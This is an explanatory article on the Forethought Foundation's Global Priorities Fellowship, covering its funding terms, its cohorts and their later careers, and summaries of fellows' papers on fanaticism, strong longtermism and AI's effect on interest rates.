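# The Forethought Foundation's Global Priorities Fellowship

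## What the fellowship offered and how its terms changed

The Global Priorities Fellowship was a programme for graduate students, mainly in economics and philosophy, whose research was relevant to how to do the most good. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, a small organisation in Oxford directed by the philosopher William MacAskill, opened applications in November 2018. Fellows stayed at their own universities, anywhere in the world, and received £5,000 a year, some coaching, and a yearly meeting in Oxford with others working on similar problems. For 2023 the programme merged with a summer scheme run by the foundation's close partner, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the University of Oxford.

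Global priorities research is the study of how someone with limited resources can use them to improve the world as much as possible. It is partly philosophical and partly economic. In 2018, for instance, researchers at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were asking whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit should ever settle a decision, and what rate of economic growth is best when new technologies bring both higher consumption and a risk of catastrophe. Much of the field's work concerns longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual argument, summarised in GPI's 2021 announcement of its *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, is that the future of sentient life may be so vast that improving it matters more than anything nearer to hand. Strong longtermism is more exact and more demanding. GPI's 2018–19 report described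 it as the view that, in a wide class of decisions, the best option given what one can know beforehand is among the few with the best effects on the very long run. If that is right, one can often ignore short-run effects when choosing. GPI's working papers from that year included both a defence of the view and attacks on it. One paper examined the objection that effects so far ahead are close to impossible to predict, and another argued that even if the longtermist option is the best one, it may not follow that anybody ought to choose it.

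GPI became an institute of the University of Oxford in January 2018, and nearly all its support for students required them to be in Oxford. It had set up scholarships for incoming doctoral students, prizes for current ones, and a summer programme for visitors. PhD students elsewhere who wanted to work on global priorities could visit, but had no continuing support. The Forethought Foundation proposed to support academics worldwide, and that November GPI ended an update on its own work by referring PhD students outside Oxford to the new fellowship. A further reason for the fellowship may have been that GPI, which was founded by philosophers, was finding its economics side harder to build. A year later, its research staff with doctorates were still all philosophers. A fellowship could help by supporting economists in their own departments.

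The foundation began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism community, people who try to work out how to do the most good and then act on it. It started with four staff: MacAskill, Laura Pomarius as assistant director, and two research fellows, Aron Vallinder in philosophy and Philip Trammell in economics. Besides the fellowship, they planned to make major research grants and to give GPI practical help, for example by saving its staff time and improving visits. They also planned to make the foundation an independent UK charity in 2019, but in 2021 it still described itself as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022), which the same charity published under its new name, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), still lists Forethought among its projects as of mid-2022.

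### The first call

The Forethought Foundation advertised its Global Priorities Fellowship on PhilJobs, a job board for philosophers, on 19 November 2018, with five vacancies and a deadline of 27 December. Applicants would hear by the end of January, and payments would begin in September 2019. Full-time master's and PhD students from any country could apply at any stage of their studies, as could people who had only applied to start such a course that autumn. Applicants needed no experience of global priorities research, and the foundation encouraged newcomers to apply.

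The £5,000 a year (about $6,500 at the time) was too little to live on, and the foundation encouraged fellows to spend it on research costs such as conference fees or a computer. Fellows applied for one year at first and could then extend, through what the foundation called a simple process, until they finished their degree. A student who joined at the start of a four-year doctorate could therefore receive £20,000 in all. The foundation also planned to fund a yearly workshop where fellows would meet senior researchers, and it paid for sessions with a productivity coach because it believed that learning to work well makes a large difference to a researcher's output.

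The fellowship's most valuable benefit was the chance to enter a separate competition for full PhD funding, which was open only to accepted fellows. The foundation told applicants that fellows would have "a good chance" of winning it, and students who began a PhD in 2019 could receive the money from the first day of their studies. According to the launch announcement, the competition also covered master's degrees.

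The foundation listed five sample topics in philosophy. One was how bad human extinction would be, and in particular how the loss of future welfare compares with the loss of scientific and artistic achievement, or of any value that humanity's survival has in itself. Another, from decision theory, was whether the standard rule of maximising expected value still holds when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous, and what happens to the case for working on the far future if it doesn't. To follow the rule, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. A one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion lives then counts as 10,000 lives, so it beats saving 9,000 for certain.

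A third topic was moral convergence, or whether any sufficiently good future civilisation would eventually arrive at the correct moral view. If every such civilisation would, the main priority now is that one survives. If convergence happens only under certain conditions, improving society broadly might do more for the long run than reducing the risk of extinction.

Work on all of these can reach conclusions against longtermism, and the foundation said in its launch announcement that it would support research that "defends or criticises" the idea that the very long-term effects of our actions should be our main concern. It repeated the wording in 2021. It would also support work on what a long-term view implies for present decisions, and work that matters for the long run without being about longtermism. There is no reason to think the invitation was insincere, but a critic who accepted it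 was joining an organisation that favoured longtermism. By 2022 Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) was saying that Forethought's work included promoting effective altruism and longtermism in the media, in person and within academia.

### The 2022 call

By 2022 the foundation and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were admitting people together, through one application process for the fellowship and GPI's own Early Career Conference Programme. GPI published a single page for both. The table compares the fellowship's terms by then with those of the first call.

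| | First call, November 2018 | 2022 call |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Five | No number given |
| Who could apply | Full-time master's and PhD students | Master's and PhD students, and early-career postdocs |
| Stipend | £5,000 a year | £5,000 a year; none for postdocs |
| Duration | One year, extendable to the end of the degree | One year, renewable for a second |
| Full PhD funding | Separate competition for accepted fellows | Not mentioned |
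| Meetings | Yearly fellows' workshop | Fellows' event in Oxford and one of GPI's research workshops |
| Coaching | Productivity coaching | Productivity coaching, optional |
| Background | No experience of the field needed | Research related to global priorities research |
| Application | For the fellowship alone | Joint with the Early Career Conference Programme |

The change in duration had the largest effect on a student's finances. A new fellow could now receive at most £10,000, half of what the first call had made possible over a four-year doctorate. The change in required background was smaller than it looks. A newcomer could still get in, because GPI explained that having related research most likely meant studying economics or philosophy, and that it might consider other candidates too. Applicants had to describe their interest in and experience of global priorities research or effective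 altruism, and name two referees. Those who wanted only the fellowship sent a writing sample.

Anyone who won a place on the Early Career Conference Programme automatically received a fellowship unless they opted out. Fellows could skip the programme and take only the stipend, coaching and meetings. Master's students could have only the fellowship, because the programme was limited to PhD students, postdocs and early-career faculty. Owen Clifton, a philosophy PhD candidate at Queen's University in Canada, had both the fellowship and a place on the programme, according to the university's *Owen Clifton wins Global Priorities Fellowship*.

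The programme predated the joint application. GPI ran a first version for summer visitors in 2018, and in 2019 it hosted 14 researchers for up to about eight weeks each. The 2022 programme lasted four weeks, from 6 June to 1 July, and GPI paid for travel and accommodation. Each participant worked on one research project relevant to doing good effectively. The project could come from GPI's published research agenda or be the participant's own idea, provided it fitted the institute's mission. GPI wanted people to try something new during the visit, so the proposal didn't need to contain an original argument. It only had to name a topic and explain why it was worth the applicant's time, in a page at most.

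In Oxford, participants worked under a member of GPI's research team, and economists could also have Antony Millner or Julian Jamison as a supervisor. Participants discussed their projects with GPI's researchers and one another, commented on each other's work, and attended a two-day workshop on global priorities research. At the end, everyone presented at a conference, and GPI usually gave a prize for the best paper. GPI also used the programme to look for people who might eventually work in the field, at GPI or elsewhere. In its 2018–19 report, it had described the programme as part of its hiring pipeline.

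### The budget and the missing scholarships

It is hard to tell what became of the full PhD funding, though at the launch the foundation certainly meant to provide it. The foundation was trying to raise £1.5 million for 2019 and 2020, and had £450,000 when it made the announcement. Its rough budget put £300,000 towards staff and contractors, £170,000 towards the office, travel, software and training, and the remaining £650,000 to £1 million towards programmes, including PhD scholarships, fellowships and small research grants. Major research grants were outside the budget because the foundation expected donors to fund them directly on its recommendation.

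Forethought was well funded at first. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2021), its fund took in £1,615,961 in the year to June 2020, more than the target for both years together. It spent £536,298 that year, including about £282,600 on grants, and £625,011 the next, including £258,080 on grants. Five stipends come to £25,000 a year, so the foundation was plainly funding more people, or giving larger amounts, than the first advertisement suggested. The accounts do not divide the grants into stipends, research grants and scholarships, and they have no line for PhD funding.

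The charity's list of institutions that received its larger grants in 2020/21 includes three universities: Edinburgh (£150,677), Virginia (£51,701) and St Andrews (£49,428). None of them appears for the year before. A funder may well pay for a doctorate through the university, so some of this money could have been for scholarships. It could equally have been for research grants, and it may not have come from Forethought, since the same charity also ran EA Funds, a group of grant-making funds with far more to spend. Forethought also seems unlikely to have made all three grants, because they total £251,806 and would have left it about £6,000 for every other grant that year, enough for a single stipend. It is therefore unknown whether any fellow ever won full funding. The 2022 page does not mention the competition for it, which suggests that the foundation had dropped the competition by then,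 though GPI may just have left it out of a summary of the terms.

The stipends are easier to cost. The Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists 37 people for 2022, one of whom, Ross Pain of the Australian National University, was a postdoc and so not entitled to a stipend. If the other 36 each took £5,000, the bill was

36 × £5,000 = £180,000

for the year. This is an upper estimate for that cohort, because some of the 36 may have declined the money or deferred it. It does not include second-year payments to earlier fellows, nor the cost of coaching, events and staff. For comparison, the programme budget at the launch works out at £325,000 to £500,000 a year, so stipends on this scale would have used between a third and rather more than half of it.

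Under the old terms, a cohort of this size would also have been an open-ended commitment. Thirty-six students with three years of study left could have claimed £540,000 between them, against £360,000 under the two-year limit. The foundation may have shortened the fellowship for this reason, although its 2022 page doesn't explain the change. Forethought's fund received only £1,552 in the year to June 2021, and its balance halved to £769,374. By June 2022 the fund was in deficit, which a new grant later covered. During that year the foundation had also been publishing and marketing MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe The Future*.

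## Who the fellows were and what they did next

The Forethought Foundation advertised five places in 2018 and filled at least 14. Its page on the first cohort lists 14 people who returned for 2020, so it would omit anyone who left after one year. The foundation may have found more good applicants than it expected. Or the five places, advertised on a job board for philosophers, may have been only for philosophers, four of whom returned.

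The only other full list is for 2022, when the Forethought Foundation announced 37 new fellows. The page on the first cohort links to a list of the 2020 fellows, but neither that list nor one for 2021 seems easy to find online now. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, describes Fırat Akova as a Global Priorities Fellow at the foundation. Akova, who finished a PhD on effective altruism at the University of Warwick in 2021, is on neither of the two full lists. At least 52 people therefore held the fellowship, and the number is probably a good deal higher.

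| | 2019 fellows who returned for 2020 | 2022 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 14 | 37 |
| Economics and related policy fields | 10 | 19 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 15 |
| Politics, psychology and law | 0 | 3 |
| Studying at Oxford | 3 | 4 |
| Biography mentions AI or automation | 0 | 6 |
| Biography mentions the long run, future generations or global catastrophe | 8 | 10 |

Some fellows could fit in more than one row of the table. Brian Jabarian had been a PhD student in philosophy in Paris but was visiting Princeton's economics department, and the table lists him as an economist. Danny Bressler's doctorate at Columbia was in sustainable development, though most of his training was in economics.

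The fellowship reached students outside Oxford, as planned. Eleven of the first 14 fellows studied elsewhere, as did 33 of the 37 in 2022. The 2022 fellows came from 22 institutions, with four each from Oxford, MIT and Cambridge. Although the fellowship was open worldwide, everyone in both groups was at a university in North America, Europe or Australia.

The fellowship also reached economists. When the first two full-time economics postdocs at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) started in autumn 2020, the foundation was already supporting ten graduate students in economics or a closely related field. GPI counted the postdocs' arrival as a highlight in its review of the year to late 2021, because it could now begin building its economics side in earnest. By 2022 economists were only about half of the new cohort, and three fellows came from outside both main fields. Gah-Kai Leung studied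 the ethics of managing earthquake and tsunami risk, Daniel Goldsworthy worked on legal personhood, and Maximilian Maier studied the psychology of longtermism and of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. GPI was by then admitting people jointly with the foundation, and one of its priorities for 2022 was to build a network in other disciplines, including psychology and law. The wider mix may therefore have been deliberate, although three people are too few to be sure.

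Much of the fellows' work had little to do with the far future. In the first cohort, Lisa Ho was interested in how to provide health care and education in poor places, and Nicolas Cerkez in how anti-poverty policies change people's values and beliefs. Philip Trammell, by contrast, was studying charitable trusts that would grow for hundreds of years before paying anything out, and Hayden Wilkinson was asking whether the case for longtermism holds if every action has infinitely many effects, nearly all of them impossible to foresee. The 2022 cohort was even more mixed, with a philosopher of psychiatry, an economist who worked on income tax and sanctions, and a philosopher looking for the best account of wellbeing for governments to measure.

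Over half of the first group's biographies mention the long run, future generations or global catastrophe, compared with about a quarter in 2022. The foundation may have begun choosing fellows with a wider range of interests, but the comparison is not quite fair because the first group consists of people who chose to come back, and they were probably keener on the subject than those who didn't. Some biographies also omit the connection between a fellow's work and these subjects. The biography of Dylan Balfour, a 2022 fellow at Edinburgh, doesn't mention the future, although he worked on decisions that involve tiny probabilities of enormous value, which was one of the foundation's own sample topics.

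AI was a minority interest even in 2022, and the six fellows whose biographies mention AI or automation were doing quite different things. Caleb Maresca, at New York University, was working on how to choose investments with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. This work has no obvious bearing on global priorities. Eric Donald, at Boston University, was studying how the tax system should respond to automation. Nicholas Emery-Xu, at UCLA, studied how machine learning affects innovation and growth, and the risks of rivals competing over a technology. Fergus McCormack, who was about to start a PhD at Cambridge, listed AI among several interests, including growth and existential risk.

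The other two were philosophers. Jen Semler's doctorate at Oxford was on artificial moral agency, the question of whether a machine could be a moral agent as a person is. Paul de Font-Reaulx, at Michigan, mostly studied how humans model the world, including what they ought to do in it, and had a related interest in how artificial agents might handle such questions. AI was a main subject for three of the six (Maresca, Emery-Xu and Semler) and one topic among others for the rest.

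### Later careers of the first cohort

The table below includes all 14 returning fellows to avoid favouring those who did well. "Not traced" means that evidence of what the person did next is missing; they may still be in research.

| Fellow | Studying in 2020 | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| Danny Bressler | Sustainable development, Columbia | PhD candidate at Columbia, on the job market in 2024–25 |
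| Nicolas Cerkez | Economics, UCL | Oxford's Department of International Development (job title not known) |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | Economics, Stanford | AI programme officer, Longview Philanthropy |
| Ben Grodeck | Economics, Monash | Clinical assistant professor of economics, Purdue |
| Zoë Hitzig | Economics, Harvard | Not traced |
| Lisa Ho | Economics, MIT | Assistant professor of economics, Columbia, since 2025 |
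| Brian Jabarian | Economics, Princeton (visiting) | Fellow and principal researcher, University of Chicago Booth School of Business |
| Tyler John | Philosophy, Rutgers | Not traced |
| Petra Kosonen | Philosophy, Oxford | Not traced |
| Maximilian Negele | Economics, Oxford | DPhil candidate in engineering science, Oxford, and founder-in-residence, Forethought |
| Nicholas Otis | Health economics, Berkeley | PhD candidate, Berkeley's Haas School of Business, in 2024 or later |
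| Signe Savén | Philosophy, Lund | Not traced |
| Philip Trammell | Economics, Oxford | Not traced |
| Hayden Wilkinson | Philosophy, Australian National University (visiting Princeton) | Lecturer, University of Western Australia |

Four of the nine whose later work is known went on to work on AI, though none of them had mentioned it in 2020. All four were economists when they were fellows. Two of them moved into funding and policy. Freitas-Groff, who as a student had tried to value the long-term effects of policies, now investigates possible AI grants, according to Longview's *Dr Zach Freitas-Groff*. Negele had wanted to adapt economic models to questions about the long term. He has since studied the game theory of AI governance, led work on European AI policy at the research organisation RAND and co-founded a non-profit that advises funders, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance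 Initiative's *Maximilian Negele*. He now works mainly on what "middle powers" such as Britain and the EU can do about AI. He also has a post at Forethought, the AI strategy group that grew out of the old foundation.

The other two study AI's effects on ordinary work and business. Jabarian's projects include a field experiment with automated job interviews, according to Chicago Booth's *Brian Jabarian*. Otis runs large field experiments on generative AI and is especially interested in whether it can help people and firms that other services neglect, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Nicholas Otis*. Many economists took up such questions after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so these two could have done so without the fellowship's influence. The fellowship is more likely to have influenced Freitas-Groff and Negele, who ended up in or near the effective altruism community, but Negele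 had already been an intern in that community in about 2016, well before his fellowship.

Most of the others stayed in universities and kept working on the same subjects. Grodeck, who still mentions the fellowship on his website, runs experiments on charitable giving and cooperation, much as he did as a student. Ho, whose post is confirmed on Columbia University's page *Lisa Ho*, studies women's work in India. Cerkez received his doctorate in 2024, and his RePEc page, *Nicolas Cerkez*, lists a 2025 paper on extreme weather and support for democracy.

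Bressler had the most direct contact with government. In 2021 and 2022, while still a doctoral student, he was the climate staff economist at the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, according to Columbia SIPA's *Danny Bressler*. He also studies how countries can cooperate against global risks. His later career, too, follows the interests listed in his first biography, which included environmental economics and global catastrophic risks.

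Of the nine fellows, Wilkinson took the path that best fits what the programme's backers presumably wanted. He finished his doctorate in 2021, joined GPI as a postdoc that August, and stayed until fairly recently, when he became a lecturer in Western Australia. None of the other eight, all economists or close to it, joined GPI's research staff after the fellowship, although economists were harder for GPI to find.

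Any account of the 2022 cohort's careers will be selective. Some of the fellows were only starting their doctorates when they joined, but David Bernard was already in the fourth year of his at the Paris School of Economics, where he worked on long-term forecasting. He later became a quantitative researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, and then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He does not indicate that either job was about AI.

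### Why the careers do not measure the fellowship

Several of these people have done well, but that doesn't show that the fellowship helped them. There are good reasons to think that many would have done much the same without it.

The Forethought Foundation chose people who were likely to succeed. In its first call it said it wanted "promising" students, and it found them at some of the strongest departments in the world. Ho's CV lists five other fellowships and scholarships between 2017 and 2023, and research grants of up to $104,000, but not the Forethought fellowship. She may have left it out because labour economists wouldn't recognise it, but £5,000 a year and a coach are unlikely to have decided whether an MIT economist with that record became a professor. Freitas-Groff's profile at Longview does credit the foundation, but also the US National Science Foundation and a Stanford research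 institute, so even where the foundation's money mattered, it was one source among several.

Others were already insiders. Trammell had been on the foundation's staff when it launched, and was still working with GPI as a fellow. Wilkinson had been a research analyst at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2015–16 and GPI's head of research operations in 2018, according to the University of Oxford's *Hayden Wilkinson*, so he was returning when he moved to GPI in 2021. Kosonen was on the committee of Oxford's effective altruism group, Savén was on the board of Effective Altruism Sweden, and Freitas-Groff was an adviser to Animal Charity Evaluators, an effective altruism organisation that recommends animal charities to donors. Including Negele, six of the 14 had worked or volunteered for effective altruism organisations or GPI by the time the foundation published their biographies. The 2022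 fellows included similar cases, such as Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt, who had been a pre-doctoral research fellow at GPI. It would be odd to credit the fellowship with bringing any of them into the field, but it may have kept some of them there, which is just as hard to measure.

The first list also leaves out anyone who didn't return for 2020. If people who got little from the fellowship were the most likely to leave, the 14 will make it look better than it was. They could also make it look worse, since someone could have left because they had finished their degree and found a good job.

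The fellowship's effects are also hard to separate from those of other opportunities. In the year to late 2021, 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside GPI attended its three online workshops, and 26 early-career researchers took part in its four-week summer programme. Akova, who was also a fellow, researched the political representation of future generations through that programme. If someone who did both went on to work in global priorities research, the stipend, the four weeks in Oxford or the people they met there could each have been the cause. John's case is similarly unclear. The year after he became a fellow, he published a paper on longtermist political reform with MacAskill. The fellowship may have brought them together, but it is just as possible that John became a fellow because they already knew each other's work.

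A better test would compare fellows who were narrowly accepted with applicants who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar in ability and interest, so a gap in their later careers would be some evidence that the fellowship made a difference. With groups this small, the gap would have to be very large. Suppose the foundation followed the 15 weakest applicants it accepted and the 15 strongest it rejected, and three of the rejected applicants ended up in the field. At least ten of the fellows would have to do so for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and nine would fall just short. Pooling several years would help, provided that the foundation had kept its rankings and could find the people it turned down.

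The foundation's cohort pages contain biographies but no results. In its review of 2021, the foundation's partner, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), reported a similar problem. It had 15 full-time researchers by then but no agreed quantitative indicators of its progress. Its immediate goals included publishing in prestigious journals and, much like the fellowship, encouraging other academics to work on its topics. It could judge its progress on these goals in a general way, but for numbers it relied on crude counts, such as how many papers it had published, which didn't account for the papers' quality or whether anybody had acted on them. GPI began designing better measures in 2021, then put the project on hold when its research manager resigned.

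## Three examples of fellows' research

Fellows' papers show the work the foundation was supporting more closely than their careers do, but it is easy to overstate the fellowship's role in them. Of the three fellows whose papers are discussed here, only Hayden Wilkinson, who wrote about tiny chances of enormous value, thanked the foundation for funding. Karri Heikkinen wrote his paper before he became a fellow, and Basil Halperin and his two co-authors thanked other funders.

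### Wilkinson on fanaticism

Suppose you have $2,000 to give away. One charity will certainly save a life with it. A speculative research project will almost certainly achieve nothing, but has a minute chance of bringing an astronomical number of happy lives into existence. The rule of maximising expected value favours the research however small the chance, if enough lives are at stake. Most people find this absurd, and some philosophers reject the rule because of it. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, published in *Ethics* in 2022, argues that rejecting the rule isn't enough to escape the conclusion, and that we should accept the conclusion.

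Wilkinson defined fanaticism as the claim that for any modest value *v* and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize so large that this probability of winning it, and otherwise getting nothing, is better than having *v* for certain. His first argument comes from the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead. A 90% chance of saving ten people seems better than saving one for certain. The same trade, which cuts the chance of success by a tenth and multiplies the number of lives by ten, can then be repeated again and again.

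| Trades made | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 10^10 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 10^50 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 10^100 |

If every gamble is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, and more trades can make the chance as low as you like. Wilkinson's own trades were harder to refuse because each cut the chance by only one part in a million. It would take about 10.5 million of them to reach the bottom row.

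The argument has two premises, and a critic must reject one of them. The first is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Without it, there may be no best choice among the three. The second is that a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for some small proportional cut in the chance of winning it. A critic who denies this must say that somewhere down the table the trades stop being worth making, however large the next prize is. Wilkinson conceded that this might seem like a minor drawback.

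He therefore tried to show that rejecting the trades has worse implications. One way to reject them is to say that each extra life adds less value than the last, with a ceiling on the total. But then the better of two gambles can become the worse one when you multiply all their outcomes by the same number, which is odd if every life counts equally. A critic who avoids that has to accept something stranger, which is that for some pair of almost identical probabilities, any benefit at the higher one, however small, is better than any benefit at the lower one, however large.

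His last argument, the Indology Objection, concerns things nobody can change. The total value of the world includes whatever happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which we know little about. If your uncertainty about it is wide enough, the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Even most critics of expected value would then have to call the risky option better. For the gamble in the bottom row, this holds if your uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, and your best guess has an even chance of being wrong by more than 38,000 lives. Yet critics of fanaticism also know that they would stop preferring the risky option if archaeologists settled the facts, whatever the archaeologists found. Wilkinson thought it deeply irrational to hold a judgement that you know you would drop on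 learning more.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied in "On Two Arguments for Fanaticism" that the principle behind this objection is inconsistent with fanaticism itself. A gamble with an endless list of prizes shows why. Each prize is so much larger than the last that a fanatic would give up any prize on the list, plus one extra life, for the small chance of the next. A fanatic must then rate the whole gamble above every prize on the list. If there are two independent copies of the gamble, and one life is added to each prize in the first, the first copy is better. But once the fanatic learns which prize the first copy gave, the second looks better, whatever the result was. So fanatics also make judgements they know they would reverse.

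Wilkinson could exclude such gambles by applying the principle only where the possible outcomes have an upper and lower limit. But that would also exclude his own example, because a Cauchy distribution has neither. The Indology Objection therefore looks weak as it stands. But the reply doesn't affect the trades in the table, and I don't expect it to persuade anyone who accepts both premises. The dispute continued with Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), which argued that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism.

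In his first footnote, Wilkinson thanks the foundation and an Australian government scheme for "generous funding". He also thanks GPI, where he developed the paper during a visit in early 2020. Given his earlier ties to GPI, he may well have written the paper without the foundation's money.

### Heikkinen on adding up small claims

Heikkinen argued against *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper by Hilary Greaves of GPI and MacAskill. Greaves and MacAskill claimed both that the longtermist option is usually best and that we usually ought to choose it. The second claim needs a further argument, because many people think it can be wrong to do what has the best results. They answered that moral limits of this kind no longer apply when enough is at stake. It is wrong to lie, for example, but not when lying to a murderer would save ten people.

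Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, replied that it matters how the stakes are divided among people. Many philosophers would save one person from death rather than prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe, even if the nails added up to an enormous harm. Some of them hold that we should always meet the strongest individual claim. Others would add claims together only when they are similar in seriousness, so that ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of headaches can.

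He gave two cases in which these views conflict with longtermism. In one, Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment. She can save one life now or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over hundreds of years. Longtermists add up the ailments and choose the foundation. Heikkinen suggested that preventing human extinction may be a similar choice. Being brought into existence is plausibly a benefit, but a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty, so the case for preventing extinction also depends on adding up a vast number of moderate benefits.

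In the other case, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would give cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose fundamental research on AI has a tiny chance of greatly helping an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen relied on the philosopher Johann Frick, who holds that a claim is weaker when the benefit is less likely. Frick compares two vaccines for a million children. One leaves each child with a 1% risk of death, and the other is certain to kill 10,000 children whom we can already identify. About as many die either way, but the first vaccine seems clearly better because nobody has a strong claim against it. By the same reasoning, each future person has only a very weak claim on Sarah's money.

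Sarah's case is less damaging to longtermism than Lisa's. If identified people always came first, we would have to let any number of unidentified people die to save one we could name. Frick avoids this by counting other considerations besides the strongest claim. Heikkinen therefore had to stipulate that the research has more expected value than the cash, but not overwhelmingly more. Longtermists usually think the difference *is* overwhelming, so they could accept Frick's view and still fund the research.

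Longtermists could also answer by applying their view only where future people's claims are about as serious as present people's, which might mean concentrating on futures that contain extreme suffering. Heikkinen doubted that many real projects would qualify. They could instead say that the longtermist option is best even if nobody is obliged to choose it. Heikkinen replied that if choosing it is sometimes wrong, knowing that it is best doesn't tell us what to do.

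He thought longtermists should instead argue that the opposing views are false. One such argument resembles Wilkinson's table. If ten severe disabilities outweigh one death, then perhaps a hundred slightly milder injuries outweigh the ten disabilities, and so on down to headaches. The harms at each step are similar enough to add up, but no number of headaches may outweigh the death. Someone who adds up only similar harms must either reject one of the steps or deny that the comparisons carry over from one step to the next. Always meeting the strongest claim avoids this problem, but it implies that one death outweighs any number of people losing their legs.

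Greaves and MacAskill had offered a quicker argument, that people who ignore small benefits can't explain why we should vote. Heikkinen answered that the more plausible views ignore small benefits only when those benefits compete with something much more serious, and people rarely have to choose between voting and saving a life.

Heikkinen wrote this essay in spring 2021 and became a fellow in 2022, so the fellowship cannot have prompted it. He thanked two colleagues and a seminar audience at University College London, but not the foundation. His later thesis, *Evaluating strong longtermism* (2022), adds two more objections and then suggests how a longtermist might respond.

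### Halperin and his co-authors on interest rates

Trevor Chow, Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish asked whether financial markets expect transformative AI. They first published their answer online, in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The initials stand for artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. An academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, followed in November 2023. They later replaced "asset pricing" in the title with "real interest rates", meaning interest rates adjusted for inflation.

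Their argument is that people who expect to be rich, or dead, have less reason to save. Suppose you expect to consume 30% more next year. An extra pound will then matter less to you, and on a common assumption it will be worth only 1/1.30, or 77p, in today's terms. If you are also slightly impatient and discount the future by 1% a year, you will lend a pound only if you get back at least

1.30 × 1.01 = £1.31,

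which is an interest rate of 31%. With ordinary growth of 1%, the same sum gives 1.01 × 1.01 = £1.02, or 2%. If everyone expected growth of 30% while the rate was still 2%, nearly everyone would want to borrow and hardly anyone to lend, so the rate would have to rise.

Suppose growth stays at 1% but there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the year. You would have only a 90% chance of being alive to spend the repayment, so you would ask for 1.02 ÷ 0.9 = £1.13, a rate of 13%. The prospect of either good or disastrous AI should therefore raise interest rates. The effect on share prices is much less clear. Extinction would make shares worthless, and even if AI raised future profits, higher interest rates would reduce their value today.

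The general formula is *r* = ρ + *g*/σ, where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is growth in consumption, and ρ is impatience, including the risk of death. σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another, and it equals 1 in the example. Uncertainty about growth lowers *r*, because people save in case things go badly. But the standard deviation of growth would have to be about 76 percentage points to cancel the effect of a rise in expected growth from 1% to 30%.

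Actual rates were far below these levels. *AGI and the EMH* put the 30-year real rate in the United States at 1.6% at the end of 2022 and noted that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. It concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

To check that growth and rates move together, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, real rates were about half a point higher on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. At that average, a 29-point rise in growth implies rates about 15 points higher. Such an increase would still be hard to miss, but the calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. Growth forecasts explained at most 27% of the variation in rates in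 any regression, and usually less than 10%. The 2023 paper was to include a test using patents, meant to show that growth expectations cause rates to change, but the test was unfinished.

The theory has exceptions, several of which the authors listed. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that enriches everyone gives them no reason to save less. New goods are another exception. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Philip Trammell, a fellow in the first cohort, had already shown that a stream of new products could keep an extra pound valuable however rich people became. Neither exception affects the argument about extinction.

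The most serious challenge to the original conclusion concerns who gets rich from AI. Caleb Maresca, another 2022 fellow, at first reinforced that conclusion. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he assumed that automation would transfer workers' income to the owners of AI in proportion to their wealth, and found that this would raise rates substantially even before the AI arrived. By 2026 he had described how rates could fall instead if AI enriches mainly people who own risky assets, because the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer while the economy booms. In one model of this kind, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If that is possible, low rates are much weaker evidence of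 what investors expect.

There is now some evidence that AI news does lower interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The result is fairly fragile. After correcting for the number of bonds examined, it is significant over 15 trading days either side of a release at the 5% level on one test, but only at the 10% level on another. Over 30 days it is not significant on either.

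Under the standard model, these falls mean that an average release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or made extreme outcomes such as extinction less likely. The first reading is hard to believe, because over 30 releases the reduction would total about 1.5 points, more than all the growth in the ordinary case above. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI will improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer, but their data can't show which is right.

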